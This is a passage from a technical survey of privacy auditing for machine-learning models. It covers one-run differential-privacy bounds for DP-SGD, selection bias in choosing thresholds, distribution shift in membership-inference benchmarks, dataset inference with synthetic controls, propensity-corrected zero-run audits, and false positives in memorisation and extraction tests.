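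Guessing less often can give a much stronger bound. If the auditor guesses only on the 200 canaries with the most extreme scores and gets 160 right, the lower bound is about 1.1. Many of the guesses on the other 800 canaries were barely better than chance, which diluted the evidence from the clearest cases. But guessing less often also lowers the highest bound the audit can reach. For a perfect attack with r guesses, that maximum is again about ln(r/3), which is 5.8 for 1,000 guesses and 4.2 for 200.

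When δ is above zero, the auditor has to allow for rare outcomes in which the process reveals far more than ε permits. This increases the chance of error by at most twice the number of canaries times δ. With 5,000 canaries and a δ of 0.00001, that limit is 10%, although Steinke and colleagues show that the actual increase is much smaller for reasonable settings.

They tested the method on DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training. At each step, DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient, adds the gradients together and adds random Gaussian noise to the sum. The auditors could see every intermediate version of the model and insert artificial gradients as canaries. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and obtained these bounds:

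| ε proved for the training process | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. For a developer who was going to train the model anyway, the main drawbacks are this loss of accuracy and the work of scoring the canaries. An outsider can't add the coin flips after training, so auditing a finished model requires other methods, such as the one in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026).

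### How close one run can get to the true epsilon

The gap between a bound of 3.5 and a proved ε of 8 could come from a loose proof, a weak attack or the one-run method itself. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap is inherent in using one run.

Keinan and colleagues identify three kinds of privacy loss that one run can miss, however good the attack. Each has a simple example with an infinite ε:

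- An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor can be certain about that record, but has to guess about many others to get a strong bound, and learns nothing about them.
- An algorithm publishes the whole dataset with a probability of 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. In a typical run, the auditor sees nothing and can only guess at random.
- An algorithm reports only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other coins could work out the last one exactly, but a one-run auditor doesn't know them.

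Keinan and colleagues call the problem in the last example interference, and consider it a major obstacle to auditing DP-SGD. Differential privacy protects a record even from someone who knows every other record in the dataset, but a one-run auditor has to guess whether the model trained on each of thousands of canaries without knowing which of the others it trained on, and those others also affect the model. They prove that a one-run audit can approach the true ε only if the worst-case loss occurs often enough and the auditor can isolate it for each record. The theorems cover pure differential privacy, and Keinan and colleagues expect the same limits when δ is small.

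Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, reached a similar conclusion by treating each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel. They prove that if other canaries affect the guess about one canary, the error rate stays above the theoretical minimum however many canaries are used. They argue that one-run auditing needs at least as many independent sources of noise as canaries. For example, an algorithm that adds separate noise to each of 10,000 numbers can accommodate 10,000 canaries, one in each position. If it publishes only ten noisy numbers, the canaries have to share them. Their method gives nearly tight bounds for simple algorithms, but it assumes the guesses are independent. Their bounds for DP-SGD were higher than those from Steinke and colleagues' method, though still not tight.

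*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, September 2025), by an overlapping group, presents a method without that assumption. It makes two changes to how an auditor converts guesses into a bound.

An auditor can replace ε and δ with a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest false-negative rate that any attack can achieve at each false-positive rate. For example, suppose an attack has a TPR of 49.6% at an FPR of 1%, and the auditor knows that the process has the trade-off curve of Gaussian noise. The two rates then fix the whole curve, which corresponds to an ε of about 12 at a δ of 0.00001. The basic inequality gives only 3.9 for the same rates, because it must allow for processes that leak nothing more at other thresholds. An auditor has no reason to assume a Gaussian curve for a model trained without Gaussian noise, so the higher figure would not apply to an ordinary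 fine-tuned model.

Xiang and colleagues also change how the calculation handles abstention. Steinke and colleagues allow the same maximum success rate for every guess, even if the auditor guesses on only the 200 clearest cases out of 100,000. Xiang and colleagues calculate how accurate guesses on the clearest cases should be under the assumed curve. They prove that no attack on a single run can outperform the best attack on the same number of independent trials, so the calculation is valid even when guesses are correlated.

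Their bounds were tight for several algorithms, including one that adds Gaussian noise to each bit separately. In these algorithms, each canary has its own noise, so the canaries don't interfere with one another. On DP-SGD, the method gave better bounds than two earlier ones, but they still weren't tight. The September paper's title therefore claims more than its DP-SGD results support, but the paper doesn't contradict the limits on one-run auditing. Its method gets a stronger bound from a given set of guesses, while Keinan and colleagues' limits concern how good the guesses can be. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no conversion can produce a tight bound from poor guesses.

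Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, calculate a bound on ε from canary scores rather than guesses. At each training step, they measure how far the model's noisy update points in the direction of a canary's gradient, then add up these measurements over the run to get the canary's score. They fit one normal curve to the scores of included canaries and another to those of excluded canaries, then calculate ε from the difference between the curves, taking the lowest value consistent with sampling error. For DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, they obtained a bound of about 6.7. An earlier method based on trade-off curves reached 4.7, and Steinke and colleagues' method reached 3.3.

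This is the strongest one-run result described here for realistic private training, but it requires the auditor to see every training step and assumes that the scores follow normal distributions. The analysis also assumes that ordinary examples don't push the model in a canary's direction, which Agrawal and colleagues check by experiment, and that the canary's gradient always reaches the maximum size DP-SGD allows, which they ensure by how they construct the canaries. A developer testing its own code can meet these requirements, but an outsider with only the final model cannot. If the assumptions fail, the reported bound could exceed the true ε.

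Tighter bounds help catch programming errors. One faulty version of DP-SGD divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it, instead of afterwards, so each example could have far more influence than the noise was designed to hide. In tests by Xiang, Wang and Wang, their method detected the error at every privacy level. The method of Steinke and colleagues detected it only when the claimed ε was small, because its bounds were too loose to exceed larger claims.

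### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

Many auditors try several thresholds or numbers of guesses and report the highest bound. A higher bound can reflect a stronger attack, but each bound also has some chance of exceeding the true value, and choosing the highest makes that error more likely. Steinke and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the number of guesses this way and that it reduced the confidence of their results.

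Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect in a simulation where they knew the true privacy loss. They drew non-members' scores from one normal curve and members' scores from another, then audited the simulated process 10,000 times for each combination of curves and sample size. They aimed for 95% confidence, so no more than 5% of the bounds should have exceeded the true value. These are the results when the means were two standard deviations apart:

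| Scores in each group | Bounds too high, best threshold chosen afterwards | Bounds too high, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.4% | 0.2% |

The 19.4% in the last row is almost four times the intended limit. More data made the problem worse, perhaps because a larger sample offers more thresholds to choose from. With 100 scores, the bias stayed within the limit only because Clopper–Pearson intervals are conservative in small samples.

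According to the paper's abstract, violations occur "up to four times" as often as claimed in published audits, but that figure comes from this simulation of their method. Nobody knows how often the published bounds were too high, because the true ε of those training processes is unknown. The simulated attack was also the best one possible. With a weaker attack, a biased bound may still be below the true ε, which is probably why researchers overlooked the problem for so long. But if a regulator tested a claimed ε with a near-perfect attack and chose the threshold afterwards, almost one audit in five could wrongly flag a correct implementation.

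Dorseuil and colleagues also reproduced the main experiments from six published papers, running each 16 times and recalculating the bounds. One paper used a threshold chosen on separate data, and a more efficient valid method raised its bounds by 16% to 40%. In the other five, the best result was chosen afterwards, and the recalculated bounds were 5% to 93% lower. The table shows the lowest and highest privacy levels tested in each paper.

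| Type of audit | Proved ε | Bound as originally calculated | Best valid bound | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs, every training step visible | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −93% |
| | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 | −15% |
| One run, Steinke and colleagues | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −34% |
| | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | −13% |
| One run, with a trade-off curve | 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | −33% |
| | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 | −15% |
| Many runs, final model only, worst-case starting weights | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | −74% |
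| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | −12% |
| Many runs, final model and starting weights, artificial gradients | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 | −32% |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 | −5% |

The correction reduces the bounds by the largest proportion at an ε of 1, where the attack reveals little and more of the bound comes from luck. In the first row, it removes almost all of the original bound. At higher values, the correction changes how an auditor would judge the proof. For proved values of 4 to 16, the uncorrected bounds in the first audit were 78% to 88% of the proved ε, which suggests that the proof is nearly tight. After correction, they were 46% to 75%.

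Only part of the reduction corrects bias, because the valid methods are also conservative. In the simulations, their bounds were too high less than 0.5% of the time, when 5% would have been acceptable. Some of the original bounds may therefore have been below the true ε despite the flawed procedure. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest treating them as informative estimates of leakage but not as certified lower bounds.

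### Valid ways to choose a threshold

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold or the number of guesses before looking at the scores. This requires no extra data, but a bad choice may give a very weak bound.

Splitting the data lets the auditor choose a better threshold without invalidating the bound. The auditor divides the results at random, finds the best threshold on one part and calculates the bound on the other. In the earlier one-run example, the auditor guessed about 200 of 1,000 canaries and got 160 right, for a bound of 1.1. If they had picked 200 after trying several numbers, that bound would not be valid. Suppose they instead use half the canaries to choose what proportion to guess about, then get 80 out of 100 guesses right on the other half. The bound is then about 1.0, and it is valid at 95% confidence.

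The Bonferroni correction, introduced earlier for testing many records, uses all the data but requires stronger evidence. If the auditor lists 20 possible numbers of guesses in advance and calculates each bound with an error allowance of 0.25% instead of 5%, they can report the highest bound and keep the overall error allowance at 5%. With 160 correct guesses out of 200, the bound falls from 1.1 to about 0.9. A longer list would lower this bound further, but it might also include a number of guesses that gives a higher one.

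For many-run audits, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every threshold without a list of them. It adds the same margin to the measured error rate at each threshold. With 1,000 scores in each group and 95% overall confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A measured FPR of 40% becomes 44.3%, which hardly matters, but a measured FPR of 1% becomes 5.3%, which greatly weakens the bound. The inequality requires independent scores, so it doesn't apply to one-run audits.

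Dorseuil and colleagues recommend K-fold selection as a reasonable default. The auditor divides the results into five parts, uses one part to choose a threshold and calculates a bound on the other four. The auditor repeats this with each part in turn, allowing a 1% chance of error each time, and reports the highest of the five bounds. This was the best or second-best valid method in every audit that Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced. The auditor still has to commit to it before seeing the scores, because trying several valid methods and reporting the highest bound would reintroduce the selection bias.

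## Auditing a finished model without random inclusion

Every bound in the previous section depends on someone having chosen at random, before training, which records the model would see. A newspaper or regulator examining a finished commercial model can neither make that choice nor retrain the model. They have to compare texts that the model probably trained on with texts that it cannot have seen. The two groups usually differ in other ways too, such as age, topic or source. This kind of systematic difference, called a distribution shift, can easily look like memorisation.

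### Guessing membership without the model

Suppose an auditor uses Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 as members and articles about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. A short program could classify most of the articles correctly without querying the model, by finding the latest date in each one and guessing "member" if that date falls before 2023. A membership attack on the same articles could succeed for a similar reason, because a model trained in 2020 predicts news from 2023 poorly, whatever it has memorised.

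WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark for membership attacks, has this design. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, ran the date program on it and caught 52.3% of members at an FPR of 5%. The best published attack, which did query a model, had caught 43.2%. A classifier that looked only at which words each article contained caught 94.7%. Blind classifiers like these beat the best reported attack on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined, including these five:

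| Benchmark | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 onwards | TPR at an FPR of 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific papers, all months | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
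| Scientific papers, adjacent months | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions | Captions translated into English | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Even a one-month gap between two sets of papers can leave detectable differences in their wording. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", because OpenAI released GPT-4 that month and a computer vision conference had its deadline. The captions in LAION-MI had been filtered until members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average, but many members could still be identified by their unusual captions.

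Even where a blind classifier succeeds, the attacks may be detecting membership as well as differences in the text. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested more directly whether an attack responds to differences in date. They compared Wikipedia passages held out of the Pythia models' training with articles written after 2023, so neither group contained members. An attack based on the least probable tokens still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.7, about the same as its score on WikiMIA. When members and non-members came from the same period, its AUC was close to 0.5.

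The problem was well known by late 2024, when *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reported severe shifts in all six datasets it checked. Newer benchmarks still have the problem. On WikiMIA-24, a later version of the Wikipedia test, *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reached an AUC of 0.999 without querying the audited model, against 0.998 for the best attack. Its results also show why passing one blind check is not enough. Its classifier for LAION-MI used image features and did no better than chance, but Das and colleagues had found a clear difference between the captions of members and non-members.

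### Clean splits from checkpoints

An auditor can avoid the problem if the developer shuffled the training text and saved copies of the model during training. For a copy saved partway through the first pass, the members are the text it has already processed and the non-members are the text still to come. The shuffle alone determined which text came first, so the two groups differ only by chance.

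In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark this way from two families of open models. For Pythia, they used the copy saved after 97,000 training steps and took non-members from the data used in the next 1,500 steps. Blind classifiers scored AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected on a clean split.

The study didn't use the Pile's own validation set because the Pythia models it tested had trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, while the validation set still contained duplicates. If two similar rare documents both landed in the training data, deduplication removed one, but if both landed in the validation set, both stayed. Removing validation texts that overlap with the training data, as an earlier benchmark did, creates a different mismatch. On some splits of that benchmark, a classifier that only counts words reaches an AUC of 0.86.

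Wang and colleagues then ran six published attacks, none of which requires training reference models. On five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, their AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513. On OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, the best attack reached 0.521, with a standard error of 0.013. None of these results was significantly better than guessing.

This is good evidence that attacks requiring little compute are nearly useless on individual texts from ordinary pre-training, but not that the models retained nothing. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members per test, the benchmark could easily miss a true AUC of 0.52. It also leaves out LiRA, which did beat chance in Hayes and colleagues' experiments, because the reference models would have required too much compute. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, measured an effect of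 training that the attacks it tested largely failed to detect.

An outsider can't build such a split for a commercial model, because it requires the training data, the order in which the model processed it, and intermediate copies of the model.

### The case against membership attacks as proof

Zhang and colleagues, who proved the guarantee for ranking random canaries, argue that no membership attack on ordinary text can prove that a commercial model trained on it. They mean future attacks as well as existing ones. Their argument starts from what a false positive would be. Imagine that the developer has collected a certain article and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. The false-positive rate is then

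FPR = Pr[a model trained without the article scores above the threshold on it]

Here the article is fixed, and the false-positive rate is a probability over the models that training could have produced. Measuring it requires retraining, which random canaries avoid. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the training recipe, and couldn't afford the computation anyway. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the outsider therefore can't bound the false-positive rate, and that a judge has no reason to trust a positive result. They make exceptions for random canaries, watermarks and the extraction of long passages.

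Much depends on defining the error rate for one fixed article. This seems right for an accusation about that article, since it may be unusually easy for models to predict. But a publisher with thousands of articles might accept an error rate averaged over all of them. Liu and colleagues, whose method lists probable training texts at a controlled error rate, attribute the weakness of membership evidence partly to testing each text separately. Their average error rate can be estimated from one finished model, without retraining. However, the control texts must still resemble the non-members among the tested texts, a requirement that an outsider usually cannot meet.

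The word "impossible" also applies only to outsiders, who cannot retrain the model themselves. Hayes and colleagues retrained models thousands of times, though the models were small. A court that could order a developer to retrain a large model would do better to order a search of the training data.

Outsiders have tried three kinds of substitute for the missing models: texts written after the model's cutoff date, texts chosen to match the members more closely, and unpublished versions of the same work. Zhang and colleagues reject all three. The blind baselines justify rejecting later texts unless the auditor corrects for the shift, but the other two substitutes need a closer look.

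### Texts from either side of the cutoff

If a model's training data ends in February 2023, an auditor can compare papers from February with papers from March. Meeus and colleagues list this as one possible approach and liken it to regression discontinuity, a social science method that compares cases just above and just below a cut-off.

Zhang and colleagues object that such an audit can only cover texts from around the cutoff date. The developer may also have collected its scientific papers a year before the official cutoff, in which case none of the February papers are members, or added newer text later, in which case some of the March papers are members.

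These are good reasons to expect a weak test, but its errors would mostly be missed members rather than false accusations. If the model did train on a few March papers, those papers would score like members and make the February papers look less unusual. The risk of a false accusation comes from any remaining shift between the two months' papers. On this comparison, Das and colleagues' list of telltale words identified 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, slightly more than the best attack did. An auditor who found a signal of that size couldn't tell whether it came from the model or from a month's change in vocabulary.

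### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues accept that attacks on single texts fail and propose testing a whole collection instead. An author brings published texts that the model may have trained on, called the suspect set, and private texts of the same kind, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party then does the following:

1. Compute 52 membership scores for every text, including its loss and how much the loss changes when someone introduces typing errors.
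2. On half of the texts, fit a linear model that combines the scores to separate suspect texts from private ones. This step finds out which scores are useful for this kind of writing.
3. On the other half, compare the average combined score of the two groups with a t-test.

Averaging scores over many texts can reveal a difference far too small to classify any one text. If training shifts the combined score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the AUC for single texts is only 0.53, but with 1,000 texts in each group the expected p-value is about 0.01. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports that the evidence required for a single text and for a dataset differs by more than an order of magnitude. It also reports that repetition helps a claimant considerably, since works that appeared four to eight times became testable, and that 89% of the training effect survived the later training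 that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Averaging amplifies a distribution shift just as much. If the drafts differ from the published texts by a tenth of a standard deviation for any reason other than memorisation, the p-value will again be about 0.01, and adding more texts will make it smaller.

On the largest Pythia model, Maini and colleagues' test gave p-values below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile when they compared training texts with validation texts, and for none of them when they compared two halves of the validation set. But they had drawn those halves at random, so the experiment didn't include the kind of shift that would arise from comparing a real author's published texts with their drafts.

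Some of the positive results also look too strong. Maini and colleagues report many p-values of around 10^−30. With 1,000 texts in each group, this requires a gap of about half a standard deviation between the groups, or an AUC of about 0.64. No attack exceeded 0.521 on the clean splits of CheckMIABench. Combining 52 scores within one kind of text, on a larger model, may explain part of the discrepancy, as could a leftover difference between training and validation texts.

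### Whether drafts are fair controls

Zhang and colleagues object to using unpublished drafts because the final version is usually more polished and because publishing it changes the rest of the web. Correcting for the second problem in their Harry Potter example would require replacing the name everywhere it appears, along with everything it influenced, and retraining the model.

The second objection is decisive for a famous novel and for news that other outlets copy. Liu and colleagues found that LiRA almost always flags an article if the model trained on its near-duplicates, and they conclude that a positive score alone is not valid proof of an individual copyright claim. The objection matters less for a blog that hardly anyone quotes, because publishing the blog probably has only a tiny effect on other training data.

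Dataset inference can still give a false positive when all the text comes from one blog. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger and shuffled them before dividing them into groups, so that neither date nor topic differed systematically. They fine-tuned a model on one group, then ran dataset inference on two groups the model had never seen, treating one as the suspect set. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post, and below 0.001 with ten or more. These values are all below the usual 5% threshold, so the test wrongly indicated each time that the model had been trained on the suspect set.

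Zhao and colleagues attribute this to small differences in content between the groups. The t-test probably made it worse. It treats every passage as an independent observation, but passages from one post share a topic and a vocabulary, so taking 25 from each post makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Comparing one average score per post would be safer, though it would make real training harder to detect.

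### Synthetic controls

Zhao and colleagues propose generating the controls. They cut the author's texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tuned a language model on some of them. The model then wrote a new ending for each remaining passage, given its beginning. The real endings became the suspect set and the generated ones the controls. A classifier could barely tell them apart, with an AUC of 52.2%, compared with 99% for GPT-4's paraphrases.

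To correct for the small difference that remains, they train two classifiers to separate real endings from generated ones. One sees only the text, and the other also sees the target model's membership scores. If the model never trained on the author's work, the scores should not help the second classifier. On the blog, adding the scores raised the AUC from 53.8% to 55.6% for posts the model had trained on, and from 53.8% to 53.9% for posts it had not. On 16 parts of the Pile, the test correctly identified members and non-members every time at a threshold of 0.05. Without the correction, it flagged both as training data.

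The method's weak point is its assumption that the target model's scores can add only information about membership. The scores also depend on the text, and they may reflect signs of generated writing that a small classifier trained on 2,000 examples misses. There are hints of this in the results. For European Parliament speeches that the model had not trained on, the scores raised the AUC from 51.4% to 53.9%, a bigger gain than for the Wikipedia articles it had trained on. Four of the 16 non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used would have wrongly flagged all four as training data. The method clearly improves on unadjusted dataset inference, but I would not call its false-positive rate known.

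Commercial services often hide token probabilities, which rules out most of these scores. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) works without token probabilities by fine-tuning the model on part of the suspect data and measuring how its completions of the rest change. The method calibrates the result on texts that the model was certainly not trained on, so an auditor still has to find fair controls.

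### The zero-run audit

Another approach is to estimate how much members and non-members differ and correct for the effect. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) tested this on photographs, using mostly clean images as members and mostly noisy ones as non-members. Reweighting the images to correct for the noise gave an AUC of about 0.66, close to the 0.65 from a randomised comparison.

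Cebere and colleagues use the same idea in their "zero-run audit", which calculates a lower bound on privacy loss. The auditor needs a finished model, some known members and some known non-members. The audit therefore measures how much a model leaks about its training data, but can't settle whether a disputed text was in that data.

They illustrate the problem with a model that gives the same output whatever data it trained on. It leaks nothing, so its ε is 0. Suppose the members are books from before 2020, the non-members are books from after 2023, and an auditor correctly classifies 90% of them by their vocabulary. A one-run audit that assumed random inclusion would put ε at about ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and wrongly report leakage from a model that contains no information about any book.

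The correction relies on the propensity score π(x), the probability that a text in the audit is a member, judging from the text alone. With random inclusion of half the texts, it is 0.5 for all of them. For an old-fashioned book in the example, it might be 0.9. The evidence from the text and the evidence from the model then add up:

log-odds of membership = log[π(x) / (1 − π(x))] + log[P(model | x included) / P(model | x left out)]

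Pure differential privacy limits only the last term, to at most ε. Cebere and colleagues offer two ways to remove the first.

The global correction subtracts the largest value that the first term takes for any text. If every book has a propensity of 0.9 or 0.1, this value is ln 9, or about 2.2, and subtracting it brings the bound for the constant model back to zero. The method is simple but wasteful, because a few easily recognised texts determine the penalty for all the others.

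The pointwise correction treats each text separately. The auditor makes guesses as usual, then randomly discards many of those that were easy to make from the text alone. In the version Cebere and colleagues use in their experiments, the auditor keeps a guess with probability 1 if the propensity is 0.5, 0.25 if it is 0.8, and about 0.01 if it is 0.99. The auditor then counts the correct guesses that remain and applies the one-run calculation to that number.

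In a simulation with a known privacy loss, the uncorrected bound rose above the true value as the shift grew, while both corrected bounds stayed below it. The globally corrected bound soon became too weak to detect anything, but the pointwise one remained useful under moderate shifts.

### Results for GPT-2

Cebere and colleagues then audited GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, while fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. The members were 64-token passages from the training data, and a second GPT-2 model generated the non-members. Six propensity models distinguished real passages from generated ones with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68, which indicates a moderate shift between the two groups. The correction kept about 60% to 70% of the sample.

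They express privacy loss as μ, the distance in standard deviations between the two normal curves that an attacker would have to tell apart. These are the lower bounds at 95% confidence:

| Passes over the training data | μ without correction | μ with pointwise correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172–0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498–0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670–0.758 |

The ranges cover the six propensity models. At an FPR of 1%, a μ of 0.67 allows a TPR of about 5%, and a μ of 1.856 allows about 32%. Without the correction, an auditor would have reported more leakage after 37 passes than the most cautious corrected estimate shows after 150.

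The rise over time is the most convincing part of the result. The audit used the same passages throughout, so the shift between them stayed the same while the bound almost quadrupled. The model's predictions on held-out text also got worse, as expected if it was memorising. The absolute values are less certain because nobody knows the true μ. The model also made 37 passes over a small collection, which is far from ordinary pre-training, where the signal would be much weaker.

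### When the correction fails

If the propensity model misses a difference between members and non-members, the audit counts that difference as memorisation. Suppose a text's true propensity is 0.8 but the auditor estimates 0.5. The text alone gives four-to-one odds that it is a member, and the audit attributes those odds entirely to memorisation. If the propensity model instead overstates the difference, the bound only becomes weaker.

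No test can confirm that a propensity model has found every difference between included and excluded texts. Cebere and colleagues account for sampling error by re-estimating the scores on 600 resampled datasets, but resampling doesn't help if the propensity model omits a relevant feature. They recommend publishing the propensity model with the audit, so that a sceptic can try to build a better one. Agreement among several propensity models is only partly reassuring, because models that use the same representation of the text can all miss the same differences. The auditor must also keep the target model's own losses out of the propensity model, or the correction will remove real memorisation from the result.

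An audit cannot measure memorisation when the distributions of members and non-members barely overlap. Cebere and colleagues used emails from Enron as members and emails from a spam-filtering dataset as non-members. Classifiers separated the two with AUCs of about 0.98, and the corrected bound fell to zero. The bound would have been zero even for a model that had memorised every email, so it is not evidence of privacy.

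Official test sets can fail as well. Classifiers distinguished the training and test sets of a collection of wildlife photographs with AUCs of up to 0.847, although the two sets were supposed to match, and only 14% of the sample would have survived the correction. The collection also contains near-identical consecutive frames of the same animal. If one frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the model responds to both in the same way, and the audit can miss memorisation entirely.

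### Developers who paraphrase

All these methods assume that the model was trained on roughly the text that the auditor tests. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if a developer paraphrases the training texts first. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on either original or paraphrased texts and tested it with the originals. With a light form of fine-tuning, paraphrasing lowered the average AUC of eight attacks from about 0.68 to 0.58, and their average TPR at an FPR of 1% from about 5% to 2%. The models trained on paraphrases still learned the content about as well as those trained on the originals.

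The signal did not always disappear after paraphrasing. When Ertan and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, AUCs stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. They argue that this still isn't enough for a court, because paraphrasing shifts the scores and a judge has to fix a threshold without knowing whether the developer paraphrased the training data. The main risk is missing a member, so paraphrasing undermines a negative result much more than a positive one. They tested only individual texts, leaving open whether an auditor could recover the signal by combining scores from many paraphrases of the same work.

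## False positives in extraction tests

A long passage that a model reproduces from its training data is usually better evidence of memorisation than a membership score, and Zhang and colleagues exempt such extraction from their objection to membership attacks. But a match is weak evidence when the text is short or predictable, or when the prompt reveals it.

### Matches without memorisation

Short matches often come from prediction rather than memorisation. Cooper and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, with 50 tokens from each of several thousand Wikipedia passages and decoded greedily. The model got the next token right for 65% of the passages in its training data, but also for 58% of passages from after its training cutoff.

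Longer matches can be predictable too. In an early attack, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2 XL and examined those with the highest probability under the model. Some were memorised, including several hundred copies of one website's user guidelines. Most of the false positives repeated a single phrase. Once a text contains "I love you" several times, a model will usually keep repeating it, whatever it was trained on. Cooper and colleagues saw the same behaviour in an informal test of Llama 3.1 70B with the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope".

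A test can also give a false positive because the prompt contains the answer. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50-token passages word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after the training cutoff. This is clearly not extraction, but an auditor who tested only the training passages would have seen a 70% success rate and no sign of a problem.

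Prompts can also give text away less obviously. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tests how much of a book a fine-tuned model can recite. It prompts the model with a detailed plot summary of each passage and counts any run of five or more words as a match, after discarding five-word runs that also appear in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues point out that the model could still build new runs from names and phrases in the summary. Without the same test on unseen books, nobody can tell how many matches arose this way.

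### Two sports quotations

Some extraction methods search for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen text. In 2024, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues proposed that a model has memorised a text if the search finds a prompt with fewer tokens than the text. They reasoned that a prompt this short cannot spell out the whole text, so the model must supply the rest.

Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with two quotations. One was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which people have repeated for decades. The other was a remark about facing the worst case and then acting on it, which the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended.

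| Quotation | Tokens in quotation | Tokens in prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Brunson | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

Both ratios exceed 1, so by this criterion Llama 2 had memorised a sentence that did not exist when the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark looks like gibberish, but it contains several of the remark's words, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario". The Gretzky prompt has no such overlap.

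This is a single counterexample with a ratio barely above 1, and Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the definition of success to get it. In 11 of their 16 runs, the original code accepted a prompt that did not make the model recite the text by greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token, which over 23 tokens guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole remark. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues had found no false positives in their own controls, which used random strings and recent news sentences, but they ran these only on a different family of models. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but a short enough prompt does not prove it, because the same search can succeed with unseen text.

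*Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* (2025), a workshop paper by Sitawarin, Chadha, Morris and others, compares extraction methods and proposes a way to compute the false-positive rate of a memorisation test. In its comparison, stronger extraction attacks tended to flag more training text but also had higher false-positive rates, so an attack that extracts more is not necessarily a better test. At a fixed false-positive rate, some computationally expensive attacks extracted less than simpler ones.

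### The conformal test

Researchers have run extraction tests on unseen text before, mostly as a sanity check. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends the practice because any signal on such text must be a false positive. Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a standard statistical method, to turn the check into a threshold with a known error rate.

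1. Choose the passages to test, and collect N controls in the same way from text that the model did not train on.
2. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the prompts and the score. The score is typically the probability of a passage's suffix given its prefix.
3. Choose a target false-positive rate α.
4. Score the controls. Let K be α × (N + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the K-th highest control score.
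5. Claim memorisation for a tested passage only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

The last two steps are equivalent to computing a p-value for each passage, (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1), and claiming memorisation when it is at most α. This is the same p-value used earlier to compile lists of members.

Suppose a hospital tests the endings of three letters against 19 controls. The highest control scores are 0.03, 0.009 and 0.004.

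| Letter | Score | Controls at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
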